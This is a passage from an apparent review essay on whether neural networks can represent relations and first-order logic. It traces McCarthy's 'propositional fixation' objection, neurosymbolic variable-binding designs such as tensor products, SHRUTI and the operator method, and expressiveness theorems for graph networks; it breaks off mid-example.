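The call for "description, not mere discrimination" became the problem of extracting rules from a trained network. An engineer can use these rules to see what a network has learned, but McCarthy wanted the robot itself to have a description of the connecting rod, including its location.

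In 2005 d'Avila Garcez argued that the conjecture was false. He and his colleagues had designed groups of networks for modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Each network represents one "possible world", and the connections between networks represent which worlds are accessible from which. Propositional modal logic can express part of what first-order logic can express using only two variables, so he concluded that these networks go beyond propositional logic, "thus contradicting McCarthy's conjecture".

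This answers the conjecture well and comes close to answering McCarthy's own objection. If each network stands for a room, and "accessible" means "adjoining", then "possibly a kitchen and possibly a dining room" is true of the rooms that adjoin both, which nearly defines a butler's pantry. But the connections encode the floor plan, as they did the corners of the Necker cube. A different house would need different connections, though the translation algorithm could produce them automatically. d'Avila Garcez noted that the method copies concepts from world to world and so cannot handle an infinite domain. He also wrote that nobody yet knew how to learn first-order programs with neural networks.

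In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) gave a more pessimistic version of the objection. They called neural networks "essentially a propositional system" and, in a footnote, attributed the phrase "propositional fixation" to McCarthy. By their account, the networks of the day could handle propositional logic, its modal extension and some parts of first-order logic, but not all of first-order logic. Under this wording, a network that handles McCarthy's pantry and closet examples would still have the fixation, because both fall within a fragment of first-order logic. In the footnote, they described the limitation as current and attributed it to the simple models of neurons then in use.

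Three years earlier, the same two researchers had contributed to a joint survey that sounds quite different, *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017). It reported that researchers regard neural and symbolic systems as able, in practice, to compute the same things, but that nearly all the equivalence results prove only that an equivalent system exists and give no method for building it.

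The two statements are compatible if "represent" means more than "compute". In a network that encodes propositional logic, one can point to the unit for each statement and the connections between them. In 2005 d'Avila Garcez said he wanted to be able to see variables and their relationships in the same way. A network could answer every first-order question correctly and still not meet this requirement. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, observed that the field had no common definition of encoding knowledge in a network, which left the matter unsettled, and proposed one. Under their definition, roughly, a network encodes a set of statements if the states it settles into correspond to the ways all the statements can be true together.

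The claim reached its strongest form in a footnote dated December 2025, by d'Avila Garcez (2025) in *Neurosymbolic AI*. He wrote that McCarthy had coined "propositional fixation" for "the challenge of first-order logic computation by neural networks". This misreports McCarthy, whose commentary doesn't discuss first-order logic. The reference list also gets the commentary's title wrong, giving it as "Epistemological problems for connectionism". d'Avila Garcez then suggested that the fixation may be "a theoretical limit of networks that are always grounded on data", which would leave them unable to represent first-order logic. He and Lamb had earlier attributed this limitation to current models of neurons, but on this view it might be permanent.

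d'Avila Garcez presented this as a possibility and gave no proof. Finite data would not be enough to produce such a limit, as another passage in the same article makes clear. There he notes that a rule beginning "for every x", extracted from a trained network, applies to all values of x even though the network saw only finitely many. What a system learned from and what its knowledge covers are therefore separate matters, and a limit on networks would have to come from how they store or use what they learn.

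The article also cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that neural networks can learn associations but can't work out what would happen if someone intervened, or what would have happened if circumstances had been different. d'Avila Garcez attributes to both Pearl and McCarthy the view that networks learn only correlations. McCarthy said nothing about correlation, and the two limits are independent. A network that learns that adjoining rooms tend to have the same wallpaper has learned a correlation between related objects. Whether smoking causes cancer is a causal question about two properties of the same person.

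### Why the objection lasted

The main reason is that it described a real gap. In 2004 Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, in *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, admitted that they knew of no network that handled structured objects satisfactorily. They were trying to build such networks themselves, so they had no wish to exaggerate the difficulty. They listed nine open questions:

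1. How can a network represent and manipulate first-order terms?
2. How can one extract first-order rules from a network?
3. How can one understand distributed representations symbolically?
4. How can one combine backpropagation and similar methods with symbolic knowledge?
5. How can a network represent several instances of the same rule?
6. How can neuroscience help to make the systems biologically feasible?
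7. How is the subject related to chaos theory?
8. What would a general theory of such systems look like?
9. Can the theory outperform conventional methods in a real application?

The first question concerns nested expressions such as "the mother of the mother of Ann". In one family of systems, the number of units grew with the square of the expression's size, and the number of connections grew with the cube. Another family compressed each expression into a fixed-length list of numbers, but could not reliably store and recall expressions nested more than five levels deep.

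The fifth question resembles the problem of the house with an unknown number of rooms. To prove that somebody is Ann's ancestor, a system may have to apply the rule "a parent of an ancestor is an ancestor" once for each generation, and it can't know the number of generations in advance. Some networks could apply each rule only once, and others only a fixed number of times. On the last question, Bader and his colleagues called every application they had seen a toy example.

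Their references include Fodor and Pylyshyn but not McCarthy. They reached the difficulty with first-order logic by another route, the problem of infinity. If a logical language has a function symbol, such as "the successor of", it can name 0, the successor of 0, the successor of that, and so on without end. There are then infinitely many basic statements, while a network has finitely many units. They did not think this made the task impossible, and they described a theorem showing that networks can approximate the meaning of certain first-order programs as closely as one likes. But the theorem gave no way to find the right network for a given program.

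The argument from infinity reappears in *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), which gives it as a serious disadvantage of grounding, and in *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which gives it as the reason first-order logic is much harder for networks than propositional logic. It supports the strong claim better than anything in McCarthy's commentary, whose examples need no function symbols and only a few rooms. Later writers who use his phrase for the problem of full first-order logic associate him with a difficulty that other people worked out.

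McCarthy's reputation probably helped the objection gain acceptance. He had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1971, and *Daedalus* chose him to write on mathematical logic for its 1988 issue on *Artificial Intelligence*. A short, memorable verdict from such a prominent researcher is easy to quote, but there is no direct evidence that researchers accepted it for that reason. The verdict was also less partisan than it might seem, because McCarthy criticised AI programs that were largely symbolic too. In his Turing lecture, as quoted by Normand in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he said that AI programs had obviously "suffered from a lack of generality" since 1958.

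Closing the gap also became the purpose of a research community. Bader and Hitzler's 2005 survey, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, used the distinction between propositional and first-order logic as a major way to classify the field's systems. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described deductive reasoning as very hard for deep learning, based on a small number of experiments, and presented work on the problem as a promising line of research. People who want to add logic to networks benefit from the claim that networks lack it, but this is a weak reason to be suspicious of the claim, because the same people built many of the early counterexamples.

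Neurosymbolic systems also often stopped short of full first-order logic. According to *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025), by d'Avila Garcez and Odense, methods for encoding logic programs in networks generally assume a finite domain, which makes grounding possible. The distinction between propositional and first-order logic therefore remained relevant, since researchers had to state which kind each new system handled.

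### Whether deep learning answered it

Mainstream deep learning researchers took up the underlying problem, though apparently with little reference to McCarthy. In 2019 Marcus debated it in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) quotes both sides. Marcus thought it "unrealistic" to expect one uniform architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning. Bengio held that a system can reason step by step "while staying in a deep learning framework". But he and his colleagues also wrote, in an article that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb cite, that current methods seemed weak at generalising beyond the kind of data they were trained on.

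Greff and colleagues made a similar concession in 2020, writing that neural networks mostly learn surface statistics and lack some kinds of generalisation that symbolic systems have by design. They proposed improving the networks and divided the work into three tasks: separating the input into objects, keeping each object's features together, and combining objects into larger structures. A network would have to do all three to identify the rooms of an unfamiliar house.

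Meanwhile, graph networks and the transformer's attention had given neural networks ways to take in relations, although the transformer's designers were trying to improve machine translation. These developments bear directly on McCarthy's 1988 objection, but they have received little attention in the literature that kept his phrase in use. d'Avila Garcez complains that symbolic and neural research separated after the 1950s, with different conferences and journals, and his own article shows some effects of this. In it he criticises graph networks for struggling with questions that take several steps, such as naming the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The criticism may be fair, but a network that can attempt the question at all already takes in relations between a song, a singer and his mother, so it doesn't have the unary inputs that McCarthy objected to.

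## Networks designed by hand to represent relations and variables

Since the 1980s, researchers have built networks that represent relations and variables, usually by calculating the weights from a design instead of training them. These networks are the most direct answer to the claim that neural networks lack this ability. The main designs differ in where they store information about what is related to what. Some store it in products of activations, and others in the timing of signals, the digits of a single number or the wiring between copies of a network.

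### Binding by multiplication

When Smolensky told McCarthy that networks could represent relations higher than unary, one of the methods he had in mind was his own tensor product, which he described in a 1987 technical report and a 1990 article. The designer chooses a vector for each role and each possible filler. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of products, each represented by one unit. The sum of the grids for a statement's bindings represents the whole statement.

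Suppose the vector for "lover" is (0.6, 0.8), the one for "loved" is (0.8, −0.6), Mary is (1, 0) and John is (0, 1). Four units are then enough for "Mary loves John":

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Mary as lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| John as loved | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum: Mary loves John | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |

To find the lover, the network multiplies each row by the "lover" vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The first row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for Mary. For "John loves Mary" the two rows swap, and the same calculation gives John. The answers are exact because the role vectors are at right angles and have length 1.

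The units for "John as agent" that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised are a special case in which each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Their objection that two statements held at once get mixed up therefore also applies here if the network adds the statements' grids together.

The remedy is to nest bindings by treating the grid for each statement as a filler and binding it to a further role, such as "cause" or "effect". This also distinguishes "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from the reverse, but each level of nesting multiplies the number of units. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have 10, a simple binding takes 1,000 units, a binding inside another takes 10,000, and one more level takes 100,000.

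The method suits McCarthy's house fairly well. A designer can give each room a vector, multiply the vectors of each pair of adjoining rooms to get a grid, and add up the grids. Multiplying the total by the vector for r3 then gives the sum of the vectors of r3's neighbours. Because the floor plan is a pattern of activity, the same units can represent another house a moment later, which the Necker cube network could not do with its fixed wiring. Vectors of ten numbers allow only ten directions at right angles to one another, so an eleventh room needs longer vectors, or its neighbours will be mixed up with those of other rooms. The grid only stores the floor plan, and other units would have to use it to identify the closets.

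### Fitting a structure into a fixed length

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, introduced in 1991, avoid the growth in size by adding up the products in the grid along its diagonals. Two vectors of 100 numbers then produce 100 sums instead of 10,000 products. The vector for a whole statement is as long as the vector for a name, so a statement can itself fill a role in another statement.

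Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 loses information, so unbinding returns only an approximation of the filler. A separate "clean-up" memory then has to find the known vector closest to that approximation. Each further level of nesting makes the approximation less accurate.

Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory learns the compression through training. *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* illustrates it with a tree whose two branches are the pairs (A, B) and (C, D). Each symbol is a vector of four numbers. The network has eight input units, four hidden units and eight output units, and it learns to reproduce its input as its output. Because the input must pass through the four hidden units, their activations for (A, B) become a compressed code for that pair. The same network encodes (C, D), and then the pair of codes. The resulting four numbers represent the whole tree.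 To unpack it, the user puts these numbers on the hidden units, reads two codes from the output, and repeats the process with each until the original symbols appear.

An error at the top of the tree affects everything unpacked below it. The network also has to recognise when it has reached a symbol and should stop, which is difficult if the numbers are slightly wrong. These memories failed in tests on expressions nested more than five levels deep. Five levels may be enough for a sentence about Mary and John, but a proof or a computer program can easily need more. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, report that the performance of both Plate's and Pollack's methods falls quickly with depth.

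### Binding by timing

In 1993 Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde described SHRUTI, a network in which units fire in a regular rhythm. Each object has a unit, and each predicate has a unit for each of its places. An object fills a place when its unit fires at the same moment in the cycle as the place's unit. Rules are connections from the places of one predicate to those of another.

A small knowledge base in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* contains the rules that people own what somebody gives them, that they own what they buy, and that they can sell what they own. One of its facts is that John gave Josephine a book. Suppose the user asks whether Josephine can sell the book:

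1. Josephine's unit and the "seller" place of "can sell" fire together at the start of each cycle. The book's unit and the "thing sold" place fire together slightly later.
2. Activity travels backwards along the rules and keeps its timing. The "owner" place of "owns" starts firing with Josephine, and so does the "recipient" place of "gives". The "thing owned" and the "gift" fire with the book.
3. A unit wired for the fact about John's gift detects that the recipient coincides with Josephine and the gift with the book. It sends a signal back along the chain, and the answer is yes.

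SHRUTI stores the rule about giving only once. The rule has three variables, so grounding it for 1,000 objects would produce a billion instances. SHRUTI instead uses one connection for the owner and another for the thing owned, and these same connections work for any owner and any thing owned. This is full variable binding, which a unary list of features lacks.

The rhythm limits how many objects can take part in one inference. If a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds and signals have to be 5 milliseconds apart to remain distinct, there is room for five objects. The rhythm doesn't limit the number of bindings, because any number of places can share a moment. Each relation can also hold only a fixed number of instances at a time. According to Bader and colleagues, this can't be a general solution, because some problems need exponentially many copies of a rule even in a language without function symbols.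 SHRUTI's language has no function symbols, only constants and relations, so it has no terms like "the mother of Ann".

The basic design has trouble with McCarthy's closet example, which needs a rule such as "x is a closet if x adjoins y and y is a bedroom". Asking whether r1 is a closet assigns a moment to r1 but not to y. The unit for one fact can signal that r1 adjoins something, and the unit for another fact can signal that something is a bedroom, but no part of the circuit checks that these are the same room. A network with two-place predicates and reusable rules can therefore still fail when applying a rule requires finding an object the question did not mention.

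Hitzler and colleagues call SHRUTI "propositional in nature" because it has finitely many constants, which is correct about what it can express. But by that standard, a network that labelled every room of every house with up to a hundred rooms would also be propositional, even though it would satisfy McCarthy. The term also covers both a network that stores a rule once and one that stores a billion instances of it.

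### Binding by pointers

Besold and colleagues describe a design by Gadi Pinkas and his colleagues that handles quantified rules without grounding them. It uses networks with symmetric connections, which settle into states of low "energy". The designer turns each requirement into a penalty. For example, "if X then Y" becomes X(1 − Y), which is 1 when X is on and Y is off, and 0 otherwise. The energy is the weighted sum of all the penalties, and the units switch on and off in ways that tend to reduce it. A state with no penalties meets every requirement.

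Here the requirements define a valid proof. For instance, each line must be a premise or follow from earlier lines. The user keeps the units for the premises and the question switched on, and the network settles into a pattern that represents a chain of steps to the answer. Groups of units called binders link the parts of this pattern by acting as pointers. Two items are bound if the same binder points to both. Binders can also point to other binders, so the network can represent nested terms and whole proofs. A compiler produces the weights automatically and has generated networks with thousands of units and tens of thousands of connections for this kind of problem.

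The network can store the premises in the activity of its units instead of in its weights, so adding a premise doesn't require changing any connections. This is close to what McCarthy wanted for Q and X, except that someone has to translate the sentence into logic first.

The number of binders limits the length of the proof, just as fixed memory limits a theorem prover on an ordinary computer, so this restriction is not specific to neural networks. The network can also get stuck in a state that no small change improves, although a better one exists, and then it returns a faulty proof or none. This problem is more serious, because a symbolic prover that searches systematically will find any proof that exists, given enough time and memory.

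### Turning a program into a function

Another line of work starts from a logic program, which is a set of facts and if-then rules. The program's one-step consequence function takes an assignment of "true" or "false" to every basic statement and returns a new assignment. In the new assignment, a statement is true if it is a fact or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions all hold in the input. Applying the function repeatedly draws further conclusions. If the assignment stops changing, every true statement in it is justified by a fact or rule in the program.

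Hitzler and colleagues give an exact method for turning a propositional program into a network. The network has an input unit and an output unit for each statement and a hidden unit for each rule. Each condition in a rule is connected to the rule's hidden unit with a weight of 1, or −1 if the condition is negated. The hidden unit's threshold is the number of non-negated conditions minus 0.5. For the rule that r1 is a storeroom if it is small and does not have a window, the threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit receives 1 from "small" and −1 from "window", so it fires only if r1 is small and windowless. It then switches on the output unit for "r1 is a storeroom". Connecting each output unit back to the corresponding input unit lets the network apply the rules again to the results.

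This recipe fails if there are infinitely many statements. A standard example has one fact and one rule:

- 0 is even.
- If x is not even, then x + 1 is even.

There is a statement for every whole number, and no network has that many units. In 1999 Steffen Hölldobler, Yvonne Kalinke and Hans-Peter Störr avoided this problem by coding the entire assignment as one real number. In a simple version of the code, the statement about 0 contributes 1/3 if it is true, the statement about 1 contributes 1/9, the statement about 2 contributes 1/27, and so on. False statements contribute nothing:

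r = a₁/3 + a₂/9 + a₃/27 + …, where each a is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false"

Powers of one half would not work, because 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … adds up to 1/2, so two different assignments would have the same code. With powers of one third, the codes for assignments in which 0 is not even go up to 1/6, and the codes for those in which it is even begin at 1/3, leaving a gap that allows for small errors.

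Starting with every statement false, the program runs like this:

| Step | Is 0 even? | 1? | 2? | 3? | 4? | All later numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | no | no | 1/3 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 7/18 ≈ 0.389 |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | 10/27 ≈ 0.370 |
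| Limit | yes | no | yes | no | yes | alternating | 3/8 = 0.375 |

Each step settles one more number. The function behind the table is remarkably simple. Reversing every answer changes r to 1/2 − r, moving the answers along by one place divides the result by 3, and the fact that 0 is even adds 1/3. The sum of these is

f(r) = 1/3 + (1/2 − r)/3 = 1/2 − r/3

A single unit with a constant input of 1/2 and a connection of weight −1/3 to itself computes this exactly. From any starting value, it converges to 3/8, which encodes the correct answer for every whole number. The argument that a finite network can't represent infinitely many statements therefore depends on the assumption that each statement needs its own unit.

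### Why the theorem gives no recipe

Few programs have a consequence function whose graph is a straight line. According to Bader and colleagues, the graphs appear to be self-similar, like fractals. Hölldobler and his colleagues handled such programs with a theorem by Ken-ichi Funahashi, which states that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as one likes. They proved that the consequence functions of a certain class of first-order programs are continuous when coded in this way, so a suitable network exists for each of these programs. But the theorem doesn't specify how many hidden units the network needs or what its weights are, and one can't read them off the program alone.

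The theorem also requires continuity, which roughly means that finitely many statements are enough to settle whether a conclusion follows in one step. For "5 is even", the only relevant statement is "4 is even". In the closet rule, however, y appears in the conditions but not in the conclusion. If there are infinitely many rooms, showing that r1 does not adjoin a bedroom can mean checking all of them, so no finite number of digits is enough. Hitzler and colleagues discuss such "local variables" and note that they occur naturally in practical programs. The difficulty disappears in an ordinary house, which has finitely many rooms, but the propositional recipe also works there, so the operator method adds little for the relations McCarthy chose.

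Finite precision is a more practical obstacle. A standard 64-bit number has 53 binary digits of precision, or about 33 digits in base three, so it can record which numbers are even only from 0 to 32. If noise limits a unit to an accuracy of one part in a thousand, the unit can store only about six answers. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) calls the coding impractical for this reason.

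Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler (2007), in *Connectionist Model Generation*, found a method for constructing the networks. They spread the code over several numbers, for instance one for statements about even numbers and another for statements about odd numbers, which doubles the capacity. The designer decides how many statements to track, and the method creates a hidden unit for every combination of their truth values. Each unit stores the consequences of its combination, and the unit whose combination best matches the input determines the output. The number of hidden units doubles with each added statement, so tracking twenty statements takes more than a million units.

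They also trained such a network from scratch on examples from a program for even and odd numbers. After they connected its outputs to its inputs, it settled close to the correct assignment within six steps from each of five random starting points. In another run they removed a third of the hidden units, and the network soon recovered with further training.

Bader and colleagues concluded that "the propositional fixation of many neural-symbolic systems can be overcome", but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The method first replaces the program with a finite set of its instances, so each network is in effect a table for a propositional program. A larger table gives a better approximation, but no single table covers all the numbers. The single unit with a weight of −1/3 covers them all only if its activation has unlimited precision.

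### Copies of a network, and networks that set weights

In connectionist modal logic, which d'Avila Garcez used in 2005 to dispute the propositional fixation, the relation is in the wiring between the networks for the possible worlds. In his example, world 1 has access to worlds 2 and 3. It has the rules "if s is possible, then r" and "if r, then q is necessary", and s is a fact in world 2. Activity spreads as follows:

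1. The unit for s in network 2 switches on "possibly s" in network 1, through a hidden unit that needs only one accessible world to have s.
2. "Possibly s" switches on r, and r switches on "necessarily q".
3. "Necessarily q" switches on q in both network 2 and network 3.

"Possibly" works like "there is" and "necessarily" like "for every", but both are limited to accessible worlds. "Possibly q" is true at a world x if x has access to some world y where q is true. "Possibly possibly q" requires a further step, from y to a third world. Since x is no longer needed, its letter can be reused for this third world. Two variables are therefore enough for any number of steps, which is why this logic corresponds to part of the two-variable fragment of first-order logic.

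If the worlds are rooms again, a modal formula can require that some neighbour of a room is a bedroom and that every neighbour is, but not that the room has only one neighbour, because "possibly" means "in at least one neighbour". A small room between two bedrooms would satisfy the formula, but it isn't one of McCarthy's closets, which adjoin a single bedroom.

D'Avila Garcez proposed "fibring" to avoid needing infinitely many copies for a program like the one for even numbers. In fibring, the activity of one network changes the weights of another. For example, if a unit receives x through a connection whose weight another network has set to x, the unit outputs x² for every number x. A standard network can approximate x² only within a bounded range.

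For a logic program, one network counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each count, the networks for the rules determine whether the rules yield the statement with that number. The infinitely many instances are handled one after another, so they don't each need their own copy of the networks. This method works only for a restricted class of programs with infinitely many instances, and the result still has to fit into the digits of a real number. Attention in a transformer also multiplies activations by one another, so such multiplication is now a standard part of neural networks.

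### What counts as encoding a logic

The single unit for even numbers has a final activation of 0.375, which only somebody who knows the code can read as "0 is even, 1 is not, 2 is". One could suspect that the code, rather than the network, represents which numbers are even. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025) address this in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, the published version of their 2022 proposal, by separating the network from the interpretation of its states.

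Their definition starts with an encoding function, which assigns to each state of the network a set of situations that the state could describe. An aggregation function then combines the sets for all the states the network ends up in, usually by taking their union or intersection. The network encodes a set of statements if the statements are true in every situation in the combined set and the combined set is complete enough to determine everything that follows from the statements.

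One of their examples has four objects and two properties. Applied to rooms, it could contain the rule that a room is warm exactly when it is heated, and the facts that rooms a, b and c are heated and room d is not. A network with one unit for each basic statement would need eight units, but theirs has four. Two units name a room in binary (11 for a, 10 for b, 01 for c and 00 for d). The other two indicate whether that room is warm and whether it is heated, and both switch on if at least one of the naming units is on. Each stable state describes one room, and the intersection of all four describes the whole house. Adding one naming unit doubles the number of rooms the network can represent.

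The choice of encoding function decides what is possible:

- If every statement has its own unit, no network can encode a set of statements that refers to infinitely many basic statements.
- If there are no restrictions, the result is trivial. A network with one stable state encodes any consistent set of statements, because one can simply declare that the state stands for all the situations in which they are true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this with Hilary Putnam's argument that, under a sufficiently arbitrary interpretation, every physical system implements every automaton.
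- Between these extremes, an encoding function has to preserve some structure. For instance, a small change in the network's state might have to correspond to a small change in the situation it describes.

Whether neural networks can represent first-order logic therefore depends on which encodings are allowed. If each statement needs its own unit, they cannot represent it for infinite domains, but if any encoding is allowed, they can. Odense and d'Avila Garcez do not settle which restrictions to impose, and they class the operator method as an approximate encoding with an unusual encoding function. The code for even numbers is not arbitrary, since two assignments that agree about the first twenty numbers have nearly equal codes. But it gives those numbers much more weight than the rest, which no fact about arithmetic justifies.

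Requiring a network to handle "full first-order logic" can also be unreasonable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it follows from given premises, so symbolic programs cannot do this either.

### What the designers supplied

These constructions show that networks can represent relations and apply one rule to many objects. None of them handles all of first-order logic without some limit on depth, number of objects, proof length or precision, though some of these limits also apply to ordinary computers. In each case people decided what the roles were, which units should fire together or how to code the statements, so the constructions don't show that training would find weights that do the same.

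Combining hand-built structure with training worked best for propositional rules. After designers replaced the all-or-none hidden units with smooth ones, they could translate a propositional program into a network and improve the network with backpropagation. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, whom Bader and colleagues cite, found that networks that started from such rules outperformed both hand-built classifiers and classifiers that learned from data alone.

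Networks designed to represent relations were hard to train. Bader and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that standard training either did not work on unusual architectures like SHRUTI's or destroyed the structure that gave the networks their logical meaning. SHRUTI's developers had added only very basic learning to it in 2003.

Extracting rules from a trained network was also difficult. In 2004 every known extraction method yielded only propositional rules. Such a method might extract from a network trained on houses the rule that r1 is a closet if it adjoins r2 and r2 is a bedroom, and a separate rule for r1 and r3, but never the general rule that, for every x and y, x is a closet if it adjoins y and y is a bedroom. In 2007 Bader and colleagues still called first-order extraction "a very open issue" that would need entirely new ideas. Even if a network had learned a general rule, researchers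 at the time would have had no reliable way to find it.

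## What graph networks and transformers can express: mathematical results

A theorem can cover every choice of weights that an architecture allows, so it can show what the architecture cannot do, while a hand-built network shows only what one design can do. Since about 2019 researchers have proved such theorems for graph networks and transformers, mostly by relating what an architecture can compute to what a logic can express. These results can be used to test the claim that neural networks cannot get beyond propositions, but each depends on assumptions about depth, numerical precision or attention, and changing the assumptions can change the answer.

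### How a graph network computes a formula

If x(v, i) is the vector of object v after layer i, the update rule of a graph network is:

x(v, i) = COM( x(v, i−1), AGG{ x(u, i−1) : u is a neighbour of v } )

AGG merges the neighbours' vectors into one, ignoring their order, and COM combines the result with the object's own vector. In the simplest case, AGG adds the vectors and COM is one layer of ordinary units:

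x(v, i) = σ( x(v, i−1)·C + (Σ x(u, i−1))·A + b )

The matrices C and A and the vector b contain the shared weights. The function σ replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1.

Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, asked which properties of an object such a network can compute correctly in every finite graph. They considered only properties that a first-order formula can express, and found that the answer is exactly graded modal logic. Formulas of this logic start from labels such as Kitchen(x), combine them with "not" and "and", and use a single kind of quantifier:

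∃≥N y (Adjoins(x, y) ∧ φ(y))

This means that x has at least N neighbours that satisfy φ. The modal logic that d'Avila Garcez used in 2005 covers only the case N = 1.

By the theorem, networks of this kind can compute every property that graded modal logic can express, but no other first-order property, whatever functions they use for AGG and COM. They can, however, compute some properties outside first-order logic, such as whether a node has twice as many neighbours with one label as with another (Grohe 2021, *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*).

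### The pantry and the closet

McCarthy's two examples translate into this logic as follows:

Pantry(x) = ∃y (Adjoins(x, y) ∧ Kitchen(y)) ∧ ∃y (Adjoins(x, y) ∧ DiningRoom(y))

Closet(x) = Small(x) ∧ ¬HasWindow(x) ∧ ∃y (Adjoins(x, y) ∧ Bedroom(y)) ∧ ¬∃≥2 y Adjoins(x, y)

In the pantry formula, "between" means "adjoining both". The closet formula restates the earlier definition without its third variable, replacing the condition that every neighbour of x is y with the condition that x does not have two neighbours.

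The proof by Barceló and colleagues supplies the weights. Each room's vector has one number for each part of the formula, and the network sets this number to 1 if that part is true of the room and to 0 if it is false:

- For "at least N neighbours satisfy φ", it adds up the neighbours' numbers for φ, subtracts N − 1 and applies σ.
- For "φ and ψ", it adds the room's own two numbers, subtracts 1 and applies σ.
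- For "not φ", it subtracts the room's number for φ from 1.

Suppose five rooms lie in a row, each with a door to the next: the kitchen r1, an unlabelled room r2, the dining room r3, the bedroom r4 and another unlabelled room r5. Both r2 and r5 are small and windowless and have identical cupboards, so the room network of 1986 would have to treat them alike. Here one round of messages counts the kitchens and dining rooms next door, and a further step within each room combines the two results:

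| Room | Kitchens next door | Dining rooms next door | Pantry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 (kitchen) | 0 | 0 | σ(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 |
| r2 | 1 | 1 | σ(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |
| r3 (dining room) | 0 | 0 | σ(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 |
| r4 (bedroom) | 0 | 1 | σ(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 |
| r5 | 0 | 0 | σ(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 |

The same round of messages identifies the closet. Room r5's only neighbour is a bedroom, while r2 has two neighbours, neither a bedroom.

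This supplies the specification that McCarthy asked for. The input is the contents of each room and a list of which pairs of rooms adjoin, and the output is a label for each room. The same weights work for any floor plan, and the order in which the user lists the rooms doesn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order.

If identifying one room depends on first identifying its neighbour, the network needs another round of messages. Each layer performs one round, so with L layers information can travel through at most L doors.

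### Adding up the whole house

This restriction rules out some simple properties, such as "x is a bathroom, and the house has a cellar". In a row of L + 2 rooms with a bathroom at one end, turning the room at the other end into a cellar makes the statement true of the bathroom. But the cellar is L + 1 doors away, so any network with L layers computes the same vector for the bathroom as before and gives the same answer.

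The remedy is a "readout", in which each layer also adds up the vectors of all the objects in the graph and passes the total to COM as a third input. Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with a readout can compute every property expressible in two-variable logic with counting. Formulas in this logic can reuse the variables x and y any number of times and can express "at least N", but they cannot use a third variable.

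The sentence "every closet adjoins a bedroom" belongs to this logic. A network can test it in three steps:

1. For each room, it computes b = σ(number of bedrooms next door).
2. It then computes σ(closet − b), which is 1 only for a closet without a bedroom next door.
3. It adds up these numbers over the whole house and outputs σ(1 − total).

The graph network outputs 1 exactly when every closet adjoins a bedroom, in a house of any finite size. No propositional formula can do this, because any list of propositions fixed in advance fails to cover some larger house. A graph network with a few weights is therefore a counterexample to the propositional limit, at least for finite domains.

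Barceló and colleagues left open whether two-variable logic with counting is the most that a readout network can express within first-order logic. Five years later Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, proved that these networks can express first-order properties that this logic cannot. Their example is the property that a relation puts all objects in a strict order, as "taller than" does for towers of different heights. Such a relation must be transitive, so if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. Stating this takes three variables, and Hauke and Wałęga proved that no two-variable formula with counting can express the whole property.

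The network can check whether "taller than" is a strict order by comparing how many others each tower is taller than, instead of comparing triples of towers. This works because, if no tower is taller than itself and any two towers are comparable, the relation is a strict order exactly when no two towers are taller than the same number of others. D'Avila Garcez also uses the transitivity of "greater than" as his example of a rule that should hold for any number of objects.

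Hauke and Wałęga's network used unusual operations, such as raising 10 to the power of a count. In *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, Funk and Kojelis (2026) showed that plain sums and six layers are enough. They proved that a relation on n objects is a strict order exactly when it contains n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 two-step paths. For three towers in order of height, this gives three pairs and one path, from the tallest through the middle one to the shortest. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there are still three pairs, but there are three paths instead of one, so the relation is not a strict order.

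They also proved that this extra power disappears if no object has more than a fixed number of neighbours. The first-order properties that a readout network can compute are then exactly those expressible in graded modal logic with added quantifiers that count objects anywhere in the graph. Most houses meet this condition if rooms are the objects and doors connect them, since few rooms have more than ten doors.

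### Six rooms in a ring

No choice of weights can capture certain first-order properties. For example, one house might have six rooms in a ring, each with a door to the next, while a second house has two separate wings, each a ring of three rooms. All twelve rooms have the same contents.

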